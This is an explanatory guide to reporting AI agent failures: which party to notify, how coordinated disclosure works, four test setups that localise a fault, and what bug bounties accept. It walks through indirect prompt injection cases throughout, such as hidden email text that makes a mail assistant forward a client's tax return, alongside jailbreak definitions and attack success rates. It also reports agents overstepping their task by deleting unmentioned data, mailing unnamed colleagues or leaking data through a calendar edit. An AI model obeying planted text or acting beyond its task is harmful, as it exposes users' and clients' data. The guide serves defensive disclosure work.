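# Reporting AI agent failures: when to go to the model provider, when to the application integrator, and when to both

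## Who builds an AI agent and who receives reports about it

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and using tools. For example, it reads a mailbox or runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the instructions and guardrails it works under, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. Different organisations often supply these components, so a tester who discovers that an outsider can turn an agent against its user has no single obvious place to send the report. If it goes to a company that can't change the part that failed, the company that can may never hear of the problem.

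### The parties and what each can change

The *model provider* trains a model and offers it to others. The *integrator* builds a product around a model, its own or another company's. The *scaffold* is everything in the product except the model: the prompts, the control loop, the tools, the permissions and the steps at which the software asks a person to confirm. Many companies call all or part of this the harness. A *connector* is software that links an agent to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard with its own maintainers. The other two parties are the customer who deploys the agent in an organisation and the person who uses it.

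In an invented example, a software company sells a mail assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant reaches mailboxes through an MCP connector that volunteers maintain. An accounting firm buys the assistant for its staff. An employee there receives a message from an unknown sender, containing text that the assistant can read but the employee cannot see. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction and forwards an attachment, a client's tax return, to a stranger.

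Each party could do something about this, and no two of them could do the same thing.

| Party | What it can change | In the mail assistant, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's weights, through further training; filters on its own servers | Train the model to ignore orders that appear inside a message |
| Integrator | Prompts, control loop, permissions, confirmation steps | Ask the user before any attachment leaves the mailbox |
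| Connector or protocol maintainer | The connector's code; the protocol's rules | Separate the permission to read mail from the permission to send it |
| Deploying customer | The product's settings; which staff and data the agent reaches | Allow outgoing mail only to approved addresses |
| User | The task, the tools switched on, the actions approved | Turn sending off |

The connector's maintainer has more power than its middle position in the table suggests. In its March 2026 reply to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change how the tool behaves after a customer has approved it, and that the agent cannot detect the change. A locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect.

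In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which divides the work of securing agents among five kinds of actor. Developers are responsible for the underlying models. They should anticipate how others will deploy the models, help with downstream safeguards, and keep working on defences against malicious instructions and corrupted memory. Deployers can isolate the agent from other systems, give it the least access it needs, check its inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. Tooling and harness providers supply components that the others build in. Third parties, such as shops and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Users decide what the agent is allowed to do, and the more they permit, the more damage it could cause.

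This is a sensible guide to defence, but it leaves some gaps as a guide to reporting, and the largest concerns the integrator. The Forum first describes developers as those who build "the agent or its underlying system", which would include the company selling the mail assistant. A few lines later it describes them as the people responsible for the models, which seems to make that company a deployer, alongside the accounting firm that bought its product, even though the accounting firm cannot edit a prompt. The Forum also defines tooling providers but gives them no duties. It assigns protective measures to the five groups without saying which of them should receive reports from outsiders.

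The Frontier Model Forum's brief is more helpful on layers, arguing that models and harnesses fail in probabilistic, hard-to-predict ways, while conventional fixed controls work well on the execution environment and on access to tools. Those controls also determine how far the damage spreads. In the Forum's example, which is close to the invented one, an email with hidden instructions makes an agent forward sensitive messages to an attacker. The attack works only if the agent can read untrusted mail, see private data and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would block it, for example by processing mail only from trusted senders or sending only to approved recipients. An integrator or a customer can do that without changing the model, though the Forum concedes that it makes the assistant less useful.

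### One company, several front doors

The table gives each party its own row, but one company can belong in several. The CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports for decades, treats this as normal in ordinary software. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, gives the example of a cloud provider that both makes a product and deploys it.

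Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI company with several roles. It trains the Claude models, sells agents built on them, including Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and created the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In December 2025 it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol by then, and that there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. A tester who finds a failure while using Claude therefore still has to work out whether it comes from the model, the agent or something connected through MCP.

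Anthropic runs a bug bounty on the platform HackerOne, which pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code. Reports about what the model can be led to write go to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has another form for techniques that consistently get past the safety measures on biological threats. There is also a model-safety bounty, which testers must apply to join. The channel a tester uses can determine what they may later say in public. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires everyone who joins to sign a non-disclosure agreement, while in the ordinary bounty the company supports a researcher's right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing.

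Flaws in MCP have their own reporting route, separate from these addresses. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, reporters file a private GitHub advisory against the repository that contains the flaw. If they have filed one and cannot reach the right maintainer, a Security Interest Group run by Model Context Protocol contributors helps with routing. The reporting route has changed over time, so an address copied from an old blog post may well be wrong. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, keeps an older copy of the notes to the project's reference servers, which directed reports to Anthropic's HackerOne page. Another version of that file, also called Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, describes the servers as teaching examples and rules out vulnerability reports about them.

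### How disclosure works in ordinary software

All these channels come from *coordinated disclosure*, the custom of reporting a flaw privately and timing publication so that the affected parties can fix it first. A vendor's *disclosure policy* gives its rules for these reports, and the policy's *scope* lists the products and kinds of flaw it covers.

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes the usual process for handling a vulnerability report. The US cybersecurity agency wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A researcher sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to show the flaw. The vendor acknowledges it, ideally within two or three business days, and then triages it, judging whether the flaw is real and how much risk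 it carries. The vendor's engineers develop a fix and should also look for other flaws of the same class. It is good practice to let the researcher check that the fix works.

The vendor then obtains a *CVE*, a public identifier that security teams and their scanning tools can use to track that vulnerability. It publishes an *advisory*, a notice describing the flaw, the affected versions and what customers should do. Customers install the fix. Until publication, the finding is under *embargo*, an agreed period of silence. CISA and its partners warn against long embargoes because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and against embargoes with many parties because each additional party could leak the finding. If several vendors are involved, or a vendor does not answer, a neutral *coordinator* such as the CERT Coordination Center can step in.

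The process assumes that the vendor responsible for a product can also fix it. The CISA guide uses the CVE programme's definition of a supplier, which is whoever makes, maintains or offers a product and is generally both "responsible for and capable of" examining reports about it and producing fixes. A company that writes its own code is usually both. The mail assistant's seller is responsible for its product in the ordinary sense, but it cannot retrain the model inside.

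### Why agents strain the process

NIST asked for comments on agent security in 2026. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report widespread agreement that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. In a response from Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code from data, the limits of authority and the predictability of execution (*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). For someone reporting a failure, these changes cause problems in triage, in fixing the failure and in working out who else is affected.

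Reports about agents are harder to triage because agents behave probabilistically. They inherit this from their models, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) notes, so the same hidden text may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A conventional bug mostly behaves the same way under the same input and conditions. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that reports about machine-learning systems have to meet a standard of statistical validity, because everyone expects such systems to make some mistakes. In the paper's example, a report that a spam filter missed one message is nearly useless to the vendor, but a report of an easy, repeatable way round the filter is very useful. The paper allows that some failures are unacceptable even once, and a tax return in a stranger's inbox looks like one of those.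 But the vendor's analyst still has to see the failure happen, and may close the report as unreproducible after trying the message twice without a problem.

A model has no faulty line of code for an engineer to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass data to the database in a way that keeps it from ever being interpreted as an instruction. A language model has no such division between data and instructions. It receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, regardless of who wrote the words before it. David C concludes that prompt injection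 may never be fully mitigated, and that designers should limit what a deceived system can do. He endorses the rule that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot send attachments from the accounting firm's mailbox, so the assistant should not be able to either while it is reading the stranger's message.

The model provider still bears some responsibility. Providers train models to resist planted instructions and to rank a developer's instructions above those of untrusted third parties, which can lower an attacker's success rate. But attacks can still succeed after this training, so "fixed in version 4.2" is a poor description of the result. Cattell and colleagues write that the available remedy may be retraining, a change of architecture or even a redefinition of the model's purpose. Users of a hosted model often cannot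 see which version they are using, and the problem can no longer be reproduced after the remedy. A provider could truthfully say that it has improved the model even though a tester finds that the attack still works, and neither would have a version number to settle the disagreement.

Finally, many products can use the same model. The CERT Coordination Center has long had advice for software flaws that affect many vendors at once. Under the MCP maintainers' process, the people who receive a report about one software kit check whether the others share the flaw, so that all the fixes can be released together. A vendor using an ordinary library can start from the version number and check whether its product uses the vulnerable code, but a model's version number is much less informative because the consequences depend so heavily on the scaffold. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection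 with limited effect in a tightly isolated agent could leak data from one with broad access to files and stored credentials. If the mail assistant's model is easily misled, a calendar tool and a coding tool on the same model may be too, but a product that only summarises text for its user and can send nothing faces far less risk. The seller of the mail assistant probably does not know who those other integrators are. The provider knows its customers, but not necessarily what permissions each of them has given the model.

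### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The accounting firm was hit by an *indirect prompt injection*. Someone planted text in material that an agent reads, and the agent followed it as an instruction. The attacker is an outsider with no direct access to the system. The victims are the user, who did and saw nothing unusual, and the client whose tax return went to the wrong place.

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something it is trained to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. Any harm falls mainly on people outside the conversation. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use similar wording, and people often confuse them, as Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, complained. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as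 an attack on the safety filters in the model itself (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

That difference affects who should receive the report. A jailbreak defeats the provider's training, so the provider is the natural recipient, whatever product the tester was using. An injection exploits both the model's confusion and the permissions an integrator gave it, so either company might be able to stop it.

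Usage is not settled, however. NIST's glossary agrees with Willison that *prompt injection* involves untrusted input joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Yet NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* classed jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The Frontier Model Forum also uses "direct" injection for a user overriding a system's guardrails. A report titled only "prompt injection" could therefore be classified as a jailbreak, and some security programmes reject jailbreak reports.

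Some failures have no attacker. Anthropic described to NIST an agent that has no access to email but gets a message out by editing the description of a calendar invitation, while staying within its permissions. This is hard to fit into the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues proposed the broader word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the design's intent and scope. If a tester can reproduce and document the calendar behaviour, it is a *finding* like any other, but a form with fields for the vulnerability and the attacker's method has no good place to record it.

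## Testing which party can fix the failure

A screen recording of the mail assistant forwarding a client's tax return proves that the product failed, but it doesn't show whether the model, the scaffold or the connector should change, since all three were involved. To find out, the tester runs the task many times, changing one part at a time, and counts how often the harm still happens.

Four setups are enough to test most findings. The tester first runs the full product, configured the way its customers have it. The second setup is a *minimal loop*, a short script that gives the same model the same messages and a few equivalent tools, with none of the product's own prompts or checks. The third is the product's scaffold with another company's model. For the fourth, the tester returns to the full product and either removes one permission or adds a confirmation step before the harmful action.

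Suppose the tester runs the mail assistant 40 times in each setup, with a made-up mailbox and tax return. The assistant and the figures are hypothetical.

| Setup | Harmful sends | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full product | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45–74% |
| Same model in a minimal loop | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40–69% |
| Same scaffold with another model | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 12–38% |
| Full product, with confirmation before mailing a new address | 0 of 40 | 0–9% |

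The interval is the range of true rates that fit each count reasonably well. The full product and the minimal loop were 5 points apart, but with so few runs, the product's true rate could be 25 points higher than the loop's or 16 points lower. The tester therefore can't rule out that the scaffold makes a difference. But the failure doesn't need the scaffold, since the model sends the document about half the time without it.

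The other model leaked tax returns in nine of 40 runs, a rate 37.5 percentage points lower, with an interval of roughly 16 to 55. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the choice of model does affect the rate. But nine leaks in 40 runs is terrible, and an integrator that only switched models would still have a problem. With the confirmation step, no tax return went out.

So the two companies should get different requests. The tester asks the integrator to make the assistant check with the user before it emails an address for the first time. The tester sends the provider the hidden text and the counts from the minimal loop, and asks it to make the model obey such text less often. The integrator should be told first, because its change blocks this particular loss even if the model never improves.

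### Keeping the comparison fair

The comparison works only if everything else stays the same. The tester resets the mailbox before each run, keeps the wording of the hidden text fixed, and alternates between setups. Alternating matters because providers may change the model behind an address without announcing it, as *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out. If that happened between product runs on Monday and minimal-loop runs on Thursday, the tester would mistake the update for an effect of the scaffold.

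The tester should also count what the agent did and ignore what it reported doing. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked shopping agents in 3,168 runs and judged each run by the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half the runs and mostly left the shopping task intact, so a user who checked only whether the order had gone through would usually have missed the attack. For the mail assistant, the tester should check the outbox. Recording attempted sends separately from completed ones also helps, because the provider can reduce the attempts and the integrator can block them.

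### Running the model in a minimal loop

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter form of the minimal loop, in which the model is a function *m*. In each call, the model takes a context *C*, which contains the system prompt, the history so far and the tool definitions, and returns an output *m(C)*. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold must supply the whole context each time. An attacker who controls part of the context turns *C* into a poisoned version, *C′*. The attack has worked on the model if *m(C′)* differs from *m(C)* in the way the attacker wanted, whatever the rest of the agent does next.

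This means a tester can study one call without rebuilding the agent. Bazinska and colleagues use the term *threat snapshot* for the stored call, which consists of the full context at one moment, the place where the attacker's text goes in, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1. For the mail assistant, a snapshot would capture the moment just after the connector has returned the stranger's message. A run would score 1 if the model's next output was a call to the sending tool that would email the tax return to the stranger's address. Ordinary software faults, such as a badly set permission, lie outside the snapshot, so they can't affect the result.

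An integrator can build a snapshot from its own logs, but an outsider usually can't see the system prompt and has to approximate the context. Small differences can change how the model behaves. If the script pastes the stranger's email in as though the user had typed it, the model may well obey it more often, since providers train models to trust users more than retrieved text. The script should supply the email as the result of a tool call, as the product does.

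The script should also call the provider's own API, because the provider could reasonably dismiss a result from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits whether resellers really supply the models they advertise. Calls to the provider's API may pass through its filters as well as the model, but the provider controls both, so this doesn't change who should get the report.

Studies that kept the same model and changed the scaffold differ on how much the scaffold matters. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested one model on Android phone tasks with a light scaffold and with a richer one that added planning, memory and error recovery. Attacks succeeded in 51.6% of usable runs with the light scaffold and 52.3% with the richer one, so the light scaffold's simplicity did not explain the failures. But *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026)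 found that vulnerability varied substantially between coding-agent frameworks that used the same model.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks for personal assistants. Overall attack success varied little, from 40.0% to 48.6%, but attacks that arrived by email succeeded 45.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot, a lighter framework. Email was the most dangerous attack route in Nanobot, whereas planted instruction files were the most dangerous in OpenClaw. A tester with 40 runs per setup would probably miss the 8.6-point difference in overall success.

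An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third split each question into pieces, and on the sycophancy questions it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This scaffold had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces, so the models were no longer answering quite the same question. Gringras did not test prompt injection, but a scaffold that shortens or rearranges an email before the model reads it could similarly alter a planted instruction.

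The minimal loop can't replace the test of the full product. If the model fails in the loop, that is good evidence that the scaffold isn't needed to cause the failure. A low failure rate in the loop is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the script may have left out whatever triggers the failure.

### Swapping the model

The choice of model often makes a larger difference than the choice of framework. When Wei and colleagues ran five models in OpenClaw, success rates ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. That 35-point spread is about four times the spread they found between frameworks, although they compared frameworks with only one model.

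The model swap has to happen inside the product in question. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it is risky to rely on a published ranking of models' resistance to injection instead. They paired two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect injections succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time, and how much the model mattered depended on the agent around it.

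The attack text may also work better on the model it was written for. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the others. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

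Suppose the mail assistant's tester spent a week refining the hidden text against the original model, then tried it unchanged on the replacement. Part of the drop from 24 to 9 could come from that week of work. The drop still shows that the model matters for this text, which is enough to support the request to the provider. It doesn't show that the second model is safer in general. To claim that, the tester would have to put similar effort into attacking both models.

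Dziemian and colleagues also found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model, so a single success or failure after swapping models means little.

### Removing a permission or adding a confirmation

In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Vladimir Mikhalev (2026) describes a small test that closely resembles the mail example. He gave six small open-weight models the same fifteen office tasks, some of which involved reports with planted instructions. Each model encountered a planted instruction twelve times. Two models each followed it six times, and one never did. No email from any of the six models reached an address outside the company, because the mail tool's server refused every such address.

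These models are tiny by current standards. With only twelve attempts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 24%, so the zero for the model that never obeyed may be due to chance. The zero for delivered mail is more convincing because ordinary code enforced the rule. That code refused all 18 attempts by one model and all 5 by another. In a separate run, in which Mikhalev hid the address rule from a third model, it refused all 37 attempts.

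The mail assistant's confirmation step is a weaker control because it relies on a person. The tester got 0 of 40 by declining every time the dialog appeared, but a busy accountant might click "send". The report should state how often the dialog appeared and what the tester did. It can also suggest a list of approved addresses as a stricter alternative. The tester should check that the assistant still does its normal work with the control on, since an integrator won't adopt a fix that breaks the product.

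A control helps only if it can block the particular action that causes the harm. Wei and colleagues tested NemoClaw, a framework that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits on network traffic and file access. The attack success rate was 45.8%, no better than the 40.0% without it. This may be partly because an attack could count as successful if it got the attacker's figures into a draft email, which a network limit doesn't prevent. Similarly, confirming new addresses in the mail assistant would not stop an agent from leaking a document by editing a calendar invitation.

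A tester can also check the connector by replacing it with another mail connector that has the same permissions. If the failure stops, the original connector's maintainer has something to fix. If the failure continues with every connector, the maintainer probably has nothing to fix, but could still make the integrator's job easier by separating the permission to read mail from the permission to send it.

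### Closed products and hidden models

Swapping the model is easy when the product lets the user choose it. When it doesn't, the tester can still run the other three setups if the vendor names its model. For the mail assistant, those setups give 24, 22 and 0 of 40, which is enough to support both requests. They don't show whether another model would do better, which the integrator can test far more easily than an outsider.

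If a product has no setting for confirmations, the tester can add the check to the minimal loop in a few lines of code. This shows that the idea works, but not that it works in the vendor's product.

Hidden models are a bigger problem. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 as its own model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor had not disclosed that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This came out only after Kimi employees examined Composer 2. A co-founder of Cursor called the omission "a miss". In a public reply reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and added that Cursor used Kimi through a platform run by another company, Fireworks.

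A failure in Composer 2 could thus involve three companies besides the user's own. Cursor is still the obvious first recipient, because it trained the model heavily itself and could change the weights as well as the scaffold. Moonshot would need a report only if the failure also occurred in the original Kimi K2.5, which a tester can check by running that model in a minimal loop.

Technical methods can help guess a hidden model, but none is reliable enough to name a provider in a report as fact. White and colleagues identified the model from a few turns of ordinary conversation with 98% accuracy, but they were choosing among six known candidates and had many labelled conversations from each to learn from. A commercial product could be running a model outside any such list.

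Another method tests whether two services share a model family by comparing how many tokens each counts for the same prompt. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), this worked perfectly on the pairs of services used to develop it. It could give an answer for only half of new pairs, and among those, it recognised only half of the pairs that shared a model family.

If the tester still can't identify the model, the whole finding goes to the integrator, with a request to run the swap and pass the result to its model provider. Meanwhile, the tester can try the hidden text on a few likely models in a minimal agent loop. If one of them follows the hidden instructions, the tester can report this to that model's provider as a separate finding, without mentioning the product.

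### Failures without an attacker

The same setups work for findings that involve no planted text. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to tidy up a project's tests, and the agent deletes a folder of data that nobody mentioned. The tester keeps the request and the tools fixed and restores the project from the same copy before each run.

In the minimal loop, the model gets a plain delete command instead of the product's tools. If it still deletes the data, the provider's model is overstepping its task. If only the full product deletes the data, the cause is more likely a system prompt that urges the agent to finish without asking, or a tool labelled "clean" whose description doesn't mention that it erases files. For the control test, the tester removes the delete permission or sends deleted files to a recoverable bin. Either change would let the integrator prevent the loss even if the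 model keeps making the mistake.

Accidents are harder to test than attacks for two reasons. First, the user's wording matters a great deal, and the vendor's first reply may be that the request was ambiguous, so it is worth repeating the runs with an explicit instruction to delete nothing. Second, accidents tend to be rarer than deliberate attacks. A deletion that happens once in a hundred runs has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in 40.

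In one failure of this kind in Mikhalev's test, IBM's Granite model sent 17 emails to colleagues whom nobody had named. The software running Granite applied a rule allowing only company addresses by preventing the model from writing any other kind. When a user asked for something to go to an outside mailbox, Granite sent it to a company address with the same name instead. When the rule was hidden from the model, Granite tried the outside addresses and the mail tool rejected them. The cause was how the operator had connected the rule to the model, so a report to IBM would have achieved little.

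Another of his models, from Qwen, ignored every planted instruction but tried 18 times to send company data outside because its users had asked it to. The model did what its users wanted, so a provider has little to fix, and only the company's own control could enforce its rule against sending data out.

### Whether the flaw is the injection or what the application allows

The tests show which party can fix the failure, but security researchers disagree about what to call the flaw, and the name can influence where a report ends up. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argued that prompt injection is usually just the delivery mechanism. He estimated that around 95% of the time, the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do afterwards.

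Thacker's main example is also an application that reads the user's email. He shows that a stranger's message could make it leak private data through an image loaded from the attacker's site, an outgoing email or a web request. The application can block each route separately, by not loading untrusted images, making the user approve outgoing mail, or restricting which addresses the agent may fetch. Thacker complains that some companies treat reports of such different bugs as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection". He advises naming the specific bug, such as unauthorised email sending.

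In the remaining 5% of cases, the model's judgement is the product. Thacker describes a tool that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker plants text in the logs that makes the tool ignore a real intrusion. There is no permission to remove, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the tool.

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Daniel Miessler (2025) disagreed with his friend and argued that a model's inability to tell instructions from data is a vulnerability, even if the business has to accept it. He compared it to the Pope's need to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of people is part of the Pope's job, but it is still a weakness, and calling it one keeps people looking for other ways to do the job. He also pointed out that everyone classifies SQL injection, which has a similar cause, as a vulnerability.

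Under Thacker's view, the integrator should receive the report in nearly every case. Miessler doesn't discuss recipients, but if the component itself is vulnerable, its maker should hear about it, which favours reporting to the provider. His SQL comparison supports reporting to the integrator, because reports of SQL injection go to the programmers who built the unsafe query, and nobody expects the database maker to solve the problem. But those programmers can use parameterised queries, and Miessler acknowledges that natural language offers no equivalent, which is a better reason to involve the provider than the comparison itself.

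The mail assistant results partly support both Thacker and Miessler. User approval, Thacker's proposed fix for unwanted outgoing mail, reduced harmful sends from 24 to none. Miessler's claim about the component fits the minimal loop, where the model obeyed the stranger 22 times with no product around it. Bazinska and colleagues take a position between the two, calling such weaknesses "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because the model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language also makes it useful.

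Thacker's view works better for choosing the first recipient, because it leads to the party that can stop the harm now. Miessler's view is a good reason to send the second report, because the confirmation step leaves the model just as easy to mislead, and the next product built on it may not have one. The two also agree on more than their titles suggest, since Miessler accepts that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact because bounty programmes exist to fix specific problems.

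Thacker gives no count behind the 95%, so it should not be taken too literally. Failures in the same product can also fall on either side of his line. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a planted instruction made an assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If that happened in the mail assistant, confirming outgoing mail would not help, because no mail is sent. The integrator could stop the assistant from marking messages as read, but it has no simple control that guarantees a faithful summary, so that finding should go to the provider first.

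### Choosing the recipients

The table sets out whom to contact for each pattern of results. "Control" means a permission removed or a confirmation added.

| Test pattern | First recipient | Second recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and minimal loop both fail; a control stops the harm | Integrator | Model provider | Integrator: turn the control on by default. Provider: make the model obey such text less often |
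| Product fails; minimal loop rarely or never does | Integrator | None at first | Find and change the prompt, tool or step that causes the failure |
| Failure stops when the tester replaces one connector | Connector maintainer | Integrator | Maintainer: fix the connector. Integrator: disable it until then |
| Minimal loop fails; no control stops the harm without making the product pointless | Model provider | Integrator | Provider: train the model against this failure. Integrator: add human review or warn customers |
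| Several models fail in the same product; a control stops the harm | Integrator | Provider of each model that also fails in a minimal loop | Integrator: turn the control on by default. Providers: improve resistance, using the counts for their own model |
| Vendor hides the model; a control stops the harm | Integrator | Provider, through the integrator | Add the control, test another model and forward the finding |
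| No attacker; product and minimal loop both fail; a control stops the harm | Integrator | Model provider | Integrator: limit the action or make it reversible. Provider: train the model to stay within its task |

When one company is both provider and integrator, both requests still apply, but they may have to go to different addresses within the company. Real results will often be less clear than the mail assistant's. If the counts don't clearly favour one row and the harm is serious, the tester should report the failure to the integrator and include the counts as they stand. The integrator can see the prompts and logs and run all four setups itself.

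## What bug bounties and disclosure policies accept and exclude

Testing can show which company can fix a failure, but that company's disclosure policy determines whether it will accept the report. The best-known AI companies mostly accept reports of attacks in which a stranger's text makes an agent leak data, and mostly exclude jailbreaks. Many other companies have written no rules about AI, and some have no address for reports.

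An exclusion often means only that the company won't pay for the report. Several companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties still ask testers to report them through a form or by email.

### What AI vendors' policies covered in 2025

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which covers 264 AI vendors. The researchers drew the vendors from the analyst firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including model providers, generative AI applications, coding assistants and data science platforms. To find each vendor's policy, they searched bounty platforms, the web, the vendor's own site and security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact. They found 168 policy documents and could find no reporting channel for the other 96 vendors.

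The researchers divided the documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, ineligible flaws and legal protection for testers. In the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws, they picked out 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also compared archived versions and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

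Of the vendors, 36% had no reporting channel, 40% ran a bounty, and 16% had a policy of accepting reports without paying. Most of the rest gave only a contact address. Just 18% mentioned AI. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
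| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The paper's counts are a better guide than its percentages, which vary slightly. The acceptance rate for hallucination, for example, is 17% in one place and 14% in another. The counts are also small. The ten acceptances of prompt injection come from at most ten vendors, which is under 4% of the sample.

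Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw described by its result, such as access to someone else's data, and less willing when the description named a technique or something the model wrote. This supports Thacker's advice to name the specific bug. The mail assistant's failure fits three rows of the table, and "sends a client's document to a stranger without approval" is a safer title than "prompt injection". But the rows also describe different flaws, so a new title won't turn a jailbreak that exposes nobody's data into a data-access bug.

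Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 *proactive* vendors (17%) address AI reports in some constructive way. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Adobe, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, did not reward AI issues but offered another way to report them.

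The largest group, 115 *silent* vendors (44%), had policies that did not mention AI. Such vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, one of this group, has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent by prompt injection. Another 49 silent vendors used bounty platforms whose forms include categories for AI flaws, so a tester could file a report without knowing whether it was in scope.

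The last 103 vendors (39%) are *restrictive*, a slightly misleading name because only seven of them, including Tripadvisor, refused AI reports outright. The other 96 are the companies with no channel, and the researchers suggest that some may be young firms that haven't set one up.

About 48% of model providers addressed AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. This gap is a problem for agents because the integrator can often stop the harm soonest but is less likely to have rules for receiving the report. Piao and colleagues suggest that application vendors may leave AI flaws out of their policies because they don't control the models they use. They recommend that these vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or name the AI services they depend on and direct testers to those services.

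The company selling the mail assistant may be further behind than the 17% suggests. The sample favoured larger vendors, and a preliminary look at smaller ones that use off-the-shelf AI found they had not yet started covering AI flaws.

All these policies date from 2025 or earlier, and some important ones have changed since. For example, OpenAI now pays for reports of some AI failures that it used to direct elsewhere.

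### Vendors' reasons for excluding AI failures

The most common reason for exclusion in the study was a lack of demonstrable impact, cited by eight vendors. Seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, five excluded failures that could not be reproduced, four accepted the risk because they considered it low, and two argued that the problem could not be patched. Google has also argued that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Most of these reasons apply better to chatbots than to agents.

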